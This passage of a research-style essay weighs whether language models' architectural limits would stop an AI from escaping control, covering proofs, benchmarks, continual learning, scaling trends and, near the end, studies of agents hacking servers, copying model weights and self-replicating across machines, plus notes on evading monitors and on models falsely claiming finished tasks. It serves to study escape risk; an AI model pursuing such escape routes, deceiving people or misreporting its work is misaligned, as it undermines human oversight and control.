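The hidden value was missing from the training signal, but Gray showed that two time steps of data contain enough information to work it out. The model therefore inferred a rule from its consequences, as a scientist would, rather than creating one from nothing. Defenders of the parrot view could also reply that the network built an internal representation in which interpolation works. Gray accepts that such representations exist, but notes that designing one by hand requires knowing the answer. If a network can build one by itself, calling the result "interpolation" no longer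 implies much of a limit on what it can do.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics can test whether a model goes beyond its training data. The model can't copy the proof of an open problem from that data, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that the proof is correct by verifying every logical step.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using many instances of an Anthropic model that is not public. People chose the problem and built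 the system, and the proof extends earlier work by several mathematicians. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who posed the conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he does not know how much the software PSI built around the model contributed. Human experts have since read and understood the proof.

People contributed more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes how the prime numbers are distributed, and it had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later after running several independent checkers (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

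Alpöge had worked with Claude for months. In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes supplying the plan to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and finding the right counterpart in the real problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" its human partner. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also judges that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. By contrast, Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that OpenAI got most of the 377 mathematical results it released in October from a single prompt each.

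The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, puts much more weight on the help the AI received. He argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He also stresses the role of Lean and its library of over two million lines of mathematics, which many people built over years and which has no equivalent in fields like medicine or business. He may well be right that AI needed guidance to find this proof, but the Aaronson-Ambainis result needed no comparable guidance.

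### New connections or new ideas

These proofs show that models can combine existing ideas in new ways, but it is less clear whether the proofs contain new ideas. In October, OpenAI published a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had expected that any proof would need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that this one revealed hidden connections between old ones. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, may contain something new. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, relays a description of the proof as introducing a completely new code.

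It is too early to tell whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis goes beyond the model's training data. Marcus had heard of no new technique or concept in it, while Alpöge calls one of Claude's steps astonishing. Experts told Quanta Magazine that they could not make sense of Alpöge's informal outline. In the ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians will need years to extract the ideas and explain them in their own terms.

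The distinction between recombining known ideas and inventing new ones may not matter much for the risk of escape, because a model could break into a system by combining known techniques in a new way. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). If new connections are enough to solve the hardest problems in mathematics, models that only recombine known ideas could still be dangerous.

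A better objection is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still be bad at planning a wedding. In an escape, this weakness would matter most for the steps that an agent cannot test, such as deceiving people.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that try to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, rather than how much it knows. In the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues in "ARC-AGI-2". The third version puts the player into small games without explaining the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the best models scored under 1%.

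In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, it scored 70.3% with the standard software around the model and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". Even with the standard software, the score had risen from almost nothing in eight months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard software.

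These scores don't prove that models can learn anything new as easily as people can. Once a test is famous, developers can train on similar games, so a model may recognise the type of game without having seen the particular one. Still, each version of ARC-AGI was meant to expose a weakness that more of the usual training would not fix, and none of these weaknesses has lasted.

### Frozen weights

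The University of Bath's claim that language models cannot learn independently is true in one respect, because developers normally freeze the weights after training. A method that a model works out in one conversation therefore does not carry over to the next. People keep learning on the job, so some researchers regard frozen weights as a separate limit that would remain even if a model could infer any rule from its data.

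Developers can get around this limit in several ways, each with its own gaps.

| Substitute | What it retains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Long context: keeping everything in the text the model reads | Every detail, word for word | Everything, once the text is full or the session ends |
| Stored notes: files that the agent writes and reads | Facts, plans and procedures, for as long as the files exist | Whatever the agent did not write down or cannot put into words |
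| Retrieval: searching a large collection of documents | Far more text than a model can read at once | Whatever the search misses, including patterns spread across thousands of documents |
| Further training: changing the weights | Skills as well as facts | Often some of the model's earlier abilities |

Notes and retrieval work well for facts. An agent that discovers how a company's servers are set up can write it down and use it weeks later. Skills are harder to write down. A chess player can write down "castle early", but not the feel for a position that comes from thousands of games. In-context learning partly solves this problem, because a model can pick up a procedure from a few worked examples in its notes. Sinha and colleagues found that a model that reads its own mistakes tends to make more of them, so notes can also do harm.

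Of the four, only further training changes the model itself. Its main problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which adjusting the weights to fit new material disturbs the values that older abilities depend on. In "Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts by adjusting all its weights, and its score on a set of unrelated questions fell by 89%. They then used a network with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the few slots whose activation was most specific to the new facts. This model learned as much, but its score fell by only 11%.

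Other work lets the model write its own training material. In "Self-Adapting Language Models" (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write study notes about it and then train on those notes. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better results. Without access to the passages, the model then answered 47% of questions about them correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. But it tended to forget earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

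Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in "Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning", made progress on this problem by using the same model as teacher and student. The teacher sees a worked example in its prompt, and the student learns to give similar answers without the example. This turns something the model has learned in context into a lasting change in its weights. In their experiments, a single model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

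These experiments used small models and short sequences of lessons, so they do not show that a model could learn safely for years. But they do suggest that frozen weights are not an architectural limit, since nothing in the transformer prevents its weights from changing after release. Developers keep the weights fixed because updates cost money, can damage other abilities and would require new safety tests, and because millions of users share the same copy.

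### Learning outside the developer's computers

What an escaped system can learn depends on where its weights are. If they are still on the developer's servers, it can keep notes on outside machines but has no obvious way to retrain itself.

An agent with a copy of its own weights could in principle do everything in the table, including further training. It would need suitable hardware, data and a way to tell whether an update had helped. Adjusting only a small part of the network reduces the cost of training, but a very large model is expensive to run even without training.

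A copy that never changed its weights would be at a disadvantage over time. Software companies would fix the flaws it knew about, and people defending against it could study the same model and reuse any trick that worked on it. Notes and web searches would compensate for much of this over days or weeks. Over years, the inability to build up new skills would probably matter more. Frozen weights are therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a copy could survive independently for long than to doubt that it could escape.

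### A proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

The most general argument for a limit applies to any method of learning from data, not only to transformers. In "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offer a proof that no such method can learn human-like intelligence in a feasible amount of time. The proof assumes very favourable conditions, in which an engineer can draw as many error-free examples as needed of situations and how people behave in them. The engineer must find a program of limited size that chooses human-like behaviour noticeably more often than random choice would.

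The proof works by reduction, showing that a solution to this task would also solve a problem already known to be hard. That problem is to tell, from a set of examples, whether some small program fits them perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than chance. Anyone with a fast learning method could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program beats chance. If it does, some small program fits the examples perfectly. Telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method, so under standard conjectures the learning task must be intractable too.

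Guerzhoy (2024) replied in "Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable" that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. To solve the hard problem, a learning method has to work for every possible relation between situations and behaviours, including relations constructed to be as confusing as possible. Human behaviour is one particular relation with a lot of structure, and a learning method only has to work for data like this. For example, a hungry person in a kitchen is likely to look for food, and the same is true in a slightly different kitchen.

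Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely, so that the mathematics could include the structure of human behaviour, and account for the inductive biases that every real learning system has. These biases are tendencies to prefer some solutions to others, and they may happen to suit the data. Neither task seems easy. Without such a repair, one could use the same reasoning to argue that no network can learn to recognise faces, which networks have done for years.

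The theorem rules out a learning method that succeeds on all possible data, but developers don't need one. A system also doesn't have to behave like a person in every situation to escape a sandbox. It could fall far short of human-like intelligence and still be very good at finding flaws in software.

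## Whether progress would stop at the limit

If present language models cannot do something an escape requires, such as inventing an attack that nobody has described, that limit would keep people safe only until developers had a system without it. Larger models might have the missing ability after all, as happened when PaLM passed the Word in Context test. Researchers might also replace the language model with a different design, and language models might help them find it even if they could never do what it can do.

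### What more computing power buys

Developers track the progress of pretraining through the loss, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and the software takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate". A probability of 1 gives a value of 0, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens in a test text. Researchers also call it log-perplexity.

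In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that the loss follows a power law. If developers divide the computation used for training, or compute, well between a larger network and more text, the loss is proportional to *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵, where *C* is the amount of compute. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11% (10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 0.89), and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2²⁰).

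These are poor returns, but they are regular. The trends in the 2020 paper held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They cannot continue forever, since even a perfect model could not know which name a novelist will give a character. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues added a floor for this reason in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*⁰·³⁴ + *B*/*D*⁰·²⁸

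Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *A* and *B* are constants. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text. If the supply of text runs out, enlarging the network does not reduce the last term.

An 11% cut in loss from ten times the compute could reflect a large gain in ability, because the loss is an average and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose that 10 tokens in every 1,000 depend on following a difficult argument, and that a model gives the right token a probability of 1% in those places. A better model gives it 50% and is otherwise the same. The average loss falls by only 0.04, even though only the better model can follow the argument.

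Small differences in loss also compound over a long text. Lowering the loss by 0.15 per token makes a typical 100-token passage about three million times (e¹⁵) as probable. The team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 thinks of pretraining as compression, according to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for training models. On this view, a model that predicts text better has found more of the structure behind the text, and that structure also helps the model with tasks it has never seen. But the power law predicts only the loss, not when a particular ability will appear.

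### Whether the text would run out

The most concrete reason to expect scaling to end was a shortage of text. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch forecast in "Will we run out of data?" that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens and revised the date to between 2026 and 2032. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet.

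For a while this looked right. OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But their loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and improvement in 2026, the first year after good text was supposed to run out, has been the fastest on record. The later forecast may still come true, since its range runs to 2032.

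Developers had several ways to delay the shortage of training text. "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) found that a model can train on the same text about four times and benefit almost as much as it would from new text. Models can also write new training text, and reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable answers rather than documents.

The best models may also need less text than outsiders assumed. In December 2026, McCandlish, now chief architect at Anthropic, disclosed that most of the year's Claude models each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. These include models that were the most capable in the world when released. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, and a common rule from Hoffmann and colleagues' work is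 to use 20 tokens per parameter. A run of 10²⁶ calculations would then use about 18 trillion tokens, a small part of the 300 trillion. Many developers use more text than the rule suggests, so this is only a rough guide.

Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how long this requirement takes to halve, ranging from six to eight months. At that rate, developers using the same chips gain the equivalent of ten times as much compute in about two years.

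### The loss measurements of 2026

Laboratories used to keep their pretraining loss secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposes that developers use the loss as a common measure of progress and tie shared safety standards to it. The losses were measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models had not trained on. They are low because code is more predictable than prose. The first two columns of the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the third converts the loss into a typical probability for the correct token.

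| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

METR fitted two straight lines to the data. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Under the 2020 power law, cutting the loss from 0.90 by 0.156 with compute alone would require about 45 times as much compute within a year. The exponent for OpenAI's code may well differ from the 0.05 assumed here, but no plausible increase in compute would explain so abrupt a change. OpenAI must have found better methods, or started using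 several years' worth of them at once.

The second explanation has support. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It succeeded with a model in about March 2026, which one of its founders described as the combined result of two years of research. The steep line would then partly reflect OpenAI catching up, and it would flatten once the backlog was gone.

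The measurement may also distort the curve. Some of the older models used a different tokenizer, and loss per token depends on how much text each token covers. Mowshowitz reports this concern and says the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test text.

Anthropic's figures make a pure artefact less likely. Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026), the lead author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and its loss also falls over time. The last points are for three unreleased models. According to 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and clearly beats Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on the company's internal index of ability.

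This evidence counts against the claim that pretraining has already given language models everything it can. It doesn't rule out a limit on a particular ability, because the average loss over a codebase barely changes if a model fails at the one token in ten thousand that needs a new idea. Falling loss also doesn't show that the same design produced the improvement, since a developer can change the network between models.

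A flat loss curve would be no easier to interpret, because loss measures only pretraining. OpenAI's models kept getting more capable while their loss stayed about the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, ability at a given loss has risen about half as fast (35% to 75%) as the best of these models have improved overall. So even if pretraining loss could fall no further, progress might continue at about half speed, at least for a time.

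That remaining progress may be narrower, however. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of ability when reasoning models arrived. Progress on the fourth, an unusual machine learning test in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, continued at its earlier rate. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like these. Abilities that reinforcement learning doesn't target may depend more on pretraining.

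### World models

LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, but with a different design. In "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022), he builds the system around a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a given action. It would work roughly as follows:

1. An encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a compact list of numbers.
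2. The world model predicts how that list would change after each of many possible actions.
3. A cost module scores the predicted outcomes, with lower scores for better ones.
4. A planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. The system carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

The world model predicts the compact list instead of the next image because nobody could predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and a plan rarely depends on such details. LeCun thinks language models lack this kind of understanding because text contains too little information about the physical world. By his calculation, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. That is about as much data as the text a large language model trains on, which would take a person several hundred thousand years to read.

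The comparison is striking but does not establish much. Most visual input repeats what the eye received a moment earlier, and children born blind still learn to reason and speak. Large models have also learned to play the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, which require a player to predict the effects of its actions.

LeCun also argues that such a system would be easier to control. A language model's good behaviour depends on what it learned in training, and a clever prompt may get around it. A planner with a world model can do only what minimises its cost function, so engineers could write guardrails into that function. For instance, a kitchen robot's cost function might assign a very high value to moving a knife while somebody is within reach. The robot would then reject any such plan before acting, whatever prompt it was given.

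Engineers could at least read and edit an explicit cost function, which they cannot do with a goal spread across billions of weights. But the robot's rule works only if the network correctly recognises a person, including one behind a curtain. A planner also searches for the plan with the lowest cost, so it will tend to find cases where the rule or the prediction is wrong. Most goals are also harder to define than the distance between a knife and a person. LeCun's design uses some fixed costs and a trained network that estimates future ones, but it does not specify which fixed costs would make a system behave well towards people.

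So far the evidence for world models comes mostly from robotics. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of video, then from less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, and could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised about a billion dollars in March 2026 to develop world models. No world model has come near the best language models at general work with computers. Hybrids such as Kimi K3, which has recurrent layers, depart less from the transformer and are already on the market.

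### Byrnes's "Foom and Doom"

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would work like the human brain, agrees with LeCun that language models will reach a limit, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about safety. In his two "Foom and Doom" essays (2025), he argues that the AI that succeeds language models would arrive faster than most researchers expect and would be harder to align.

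His starting point is that people built science, companies and technology with no older civilisation to copy, using brains that all learn in much the same way. In his view, language models get most of their ability by imitating text in which people have already done the thinking, so they do worse when a task requires spending months working out a subject that nobody has written about. He thinks a learning method like the brain's would not have this weakness and is probably fairly simple.

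If so, the last stage could be very short. A half-finished version of the method would do almost nothing that language models couldn't do better, so hardly anybody would pay attention to it. Byrnes guesses that once the method started to look impressive, reaching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) might take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research. He also expects it to need little hardware, since the brain runs on about 20 watts. Perhaps a single consumer graphics card could run a human-level system. Limits on large data centres would then do little to stop it.

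The argument about alignment depends on the same contrast. A language model that imitates people picks up some of their habits, including ordinary decency. A brain-like system would choose actions because it expected them to lead to reward. Unless the reward were exactly right, it would deceive people whenever it expected this to increase its reward. Innate social drives, such as caring what others think, keep most people from behaving like this. Nobody understands these drives well enough to write them as a reward function. In 2023, Byrnes had made a similar criticism of LeCun's cost module.

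The brain proves that some physical system can learn in this way, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon anybody will find the method or how much work will remain after the first success. Transformers worked well in 2017, but developers then spent years and billions of dollars turning them into today's agents. The claim that a neglected project could overtake everyone in secret is also hard to test, because a lack of visible results fits the claim and its opposite equally well. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a system of this kind.

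Byrnes's premise about language models has also become weaker. In the proofs of 2026, models went well beyond restating what people had written, though mostly in a field where a computer can check every step. Language models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, so the difference between how they learn and how their successor would learn is shrinking. That makes them more capable than Byrnes expected, but it may also give them more of the dangerous tendencies he ascribes to their successor.

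Even if Byrnes and LeCun are both right that language models have a limit, people could end up in very different positions. LeCun expects the next design to come with better controls, while Byrnes expects it to come with less warning. A successor would therefore change the estimated risk ("How a proven limit would change the estimated risk"), and only some of today's alignment work would apply to it ("What a limit would mean for alignment research").

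### Language models as AI researchers

A designer does not need the abilities of the thing it designs. The engineers who built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could not have beaten the champion it defeated in 2016. They only had to know how to build a system that learns and how to tell whether it was improving. Similarly, a language model that cannot keep learning from experience might write the code for networks that can, test them on small tasks and keep the one that learns best.

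How much a language model could help overcome its own architectural limits depends on which ability it lacks. A transformer that cannot follow 1,000 swaps in one pass can still write a program for a recurrent network that follows them easily. A model that could not come up with new ideas would be much less likely to invent a better architecture.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed account of how much research language models already do. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In a standard test, each new model has to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

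One experiment came closer to full research. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

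Models are weaker at deciding what to investigate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic considers this kind of judgment the main thing people still contribute.

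An outside assessment by METR suggests that this assistance has sped up progress. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Including models from other laboratories lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and it tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this last estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

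The blogger nostalgebraist offers a competing explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointing out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Agents were still too weak to help much then. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 looks similar and might be the result of the same change in training, a year later. METR agrees that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about what keeps the pace high now.

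OpenAI has similar plans. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, reports that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run models for internal coding rose a hundredfold in six months, and that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Investors are also funding companies devoted to the idea. Recursive Superintelligence has raised $650 million to build an AI system with the intelligence of tens of thousands of scientists, according to The Information.

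### Newport's objection

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that many key inventions are missing, and that larger language models will not supply them. He writes that the laboratories get around this by claiming that their models will work it all out themselves. Newport thinks this assumes what the laboratories need to prove. If language models lack the ability to make such inventions, they cannot invent a way to gain it.

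He is right that a faster training program is not evidence of a new kind of AI. The clearest successes so far are on tasks where people had set the goal and a computer could measure the result. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's architectures and training methods can produce good research judgment. In the least dramatic of its three scenarios, they cannot, and progress stalls and needs a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer, to resume. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in people expecting progress to continue, thinks this scenario is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off.

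But the objection does not show that progress would stop. A person could come up with the new idea, and language models that never have an original idea could still greatly shorten the time it takes to build a working system by doing most of the testing and improvement. Anthropic notes that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Newport has not seen the evidence needed to support a forecast that AI will soon design its own successor. Even so, concluding that language models' limits make the future safe would require evidence that nobody will design one.

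### Experiments and compute as the bottleneck

Testing ideas about AI requires chips, and more or faster researchers cannot make a training run finish sooner. If 40% of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which Anthropic has already seen internally, where people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

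Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

pace of research = √(labour × experiment compute)

In the model, research speed grows with the square root of labour if the number of chips stays the same, so 100 times as much labour makes research 10 times as fast. Cotra works backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much labour has increased. If better methods have doubled the overall pace of progress, and training compute is growing no faster than before, the methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Squaring this gives four to nine times as much labour. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, so she estimates about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve times.

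The square root is an assumption, and the true speedup may be smaller. If labour cannot replace experiments at all, research stops speeding up once every chip is in use. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public report, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

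The bottleneck would probably be tighter for a new design than for improvements to an old one. Engineers have tuned the transformer for nine years, so a better design might well perform worse in small tests and outperform it only in large ones. A research programme run by AI would have to use a lot of compute on candidates that looked worse at first, or risk discarding the right one. The successor Byrnes describes would be an exception, because a system that can learn on one graphics card takes little compute to test, and thousands of agents could test variants of it at the same time.

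## What escape requires and which steps models have carried out

Step 1 of the argument from architectural limits is about what an AI system must be able to do before people lose control of it. Agents have now done enough of these things, in tests and by accident, that we can compare the requirements with real events.

An agent can escape while its weights stay on the developer's servers, but it needs a copy running elsewhere to survive once the developer switches those servers off.

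### The four parts of surviving outside

*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divides this task into four parts. The institute worked backwards from an AI system that copies itself across the internet to the abilities it would need. For each part, the table gives the proposed limit that would have to hold to prevent models from doing it.

| Part | Limit that would have to hold | Reason |
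|---|---|---|
| Obtaining money or computers | Errors adding up | Ways to earn, buy or steal computing time are well documented, so only unreliability could rule them all out |
| Copying the weights out | Dependence on training data | Against good security, the agent may have to find a flaw that nobody has described |
| Running on other computers | Errors adding up, even when the agent can test its work | This is routine engineering, and error messages show what went wrong |
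| Persisting there | Errors adding up, or frozen weights | One mistake may reveal the copy, and defenders keep learning while its weights stay the same |

The table omits the limit on computation in a single pass because in all four parts an agent can write out a long calculation or have a program do it. The limit would matter if somebody monitored everything the agent wrote, so that it had to plan without writing anything down. Such monitoring is mainly a problem for the agent while it is copying its weights out, because the developer can no longer read its reasoning once a copy runs on someone else's computer.

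Some steps in an escape have substitutes. An agent that breaks into a computer does not need money or a bank account to rent one. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Kimi K3, so an agent running on that model would not have to copy them out of a developer's servers. A limit that blocked one route would therefore protect people only if it also blocked the others.

### RepliBench

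RepliBench's 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, range from signing up for a cloud computing account to copying weights off a protected server and controlling a network of machines. The institute tested seven models and used simulated versions of most outside services.

The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. This standard is generous because, if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time meets it.

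The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a server of the right size or sending cryptocurrency. They also persuaded some simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of a made-up identity card. Many tried to draw the card from scratch with simple graphics software. They also struggled to get past more realistic security around the weights and to set up copies that would keep running.

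The models failed the identity check because they lacked a good image generator, and the institute expected scores to rise substantially once they had one. None of the proposed limits explains this failure. Some other failures may not reflect a lack of ability, because models sometimes claimed to have finished a task they had not started, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

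The institute designed RepliBench to support arguments that a model cannot replicate on its own. A model that cannot do all the component tasks probably lacks this ability. Passing every task separately does not show that a model can replicate, since it might still fail to combine them.

### From separate tasks to whole copies

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole sequence in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They gave 32 models ten attempts each to start a working copy of themselves on another machine. Eleven succeeded at least once, including one small enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. But the agents already had access to the target machine, so they did not have to get past any real defences.

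*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety organisation Palisade Research, added hacking to the task. Agents had to take over a server, transfer a model's weights to it and start a copy that answered questions. The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused.

| Model | Took full control of the server | Left a working copy |
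|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open model) | 58% | 33% |

The Claude models could break into these servers from the start, so all of the improvement was in transferring and running the copy. The older models often failed to move the weights, about 119 gigabytes, or to get the copy working afterwards. Errors are supposed to accumulate in multi-step engineering like this, but nine months of development removed most of the failures.

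The Claude models copied an open Qwen model rather than themselves, because their own weights were on Anthropic's servers, where the agent could not reach them. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself, and in one run it spread from a first machine to three others on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction and with no further help. Air and colleagues then ended the experiment.

The targets were very weak. Each had one easily exploited flaw, no defensive software and login details stored where real applications rarely keep them. The agents were given the target's address, and every target had the powerful graphics chips a large model needs to run. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues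 accept most of this and think the main obstacle in the real world would probably be finding suitable servers that are open to attack.

These tests measured whether models can replicate when told to. Air and colleagues also cite the AI Security Institute, whose measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. No model tried to replicate spontaneously in those evaluations.

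### The breach of Hugging Face

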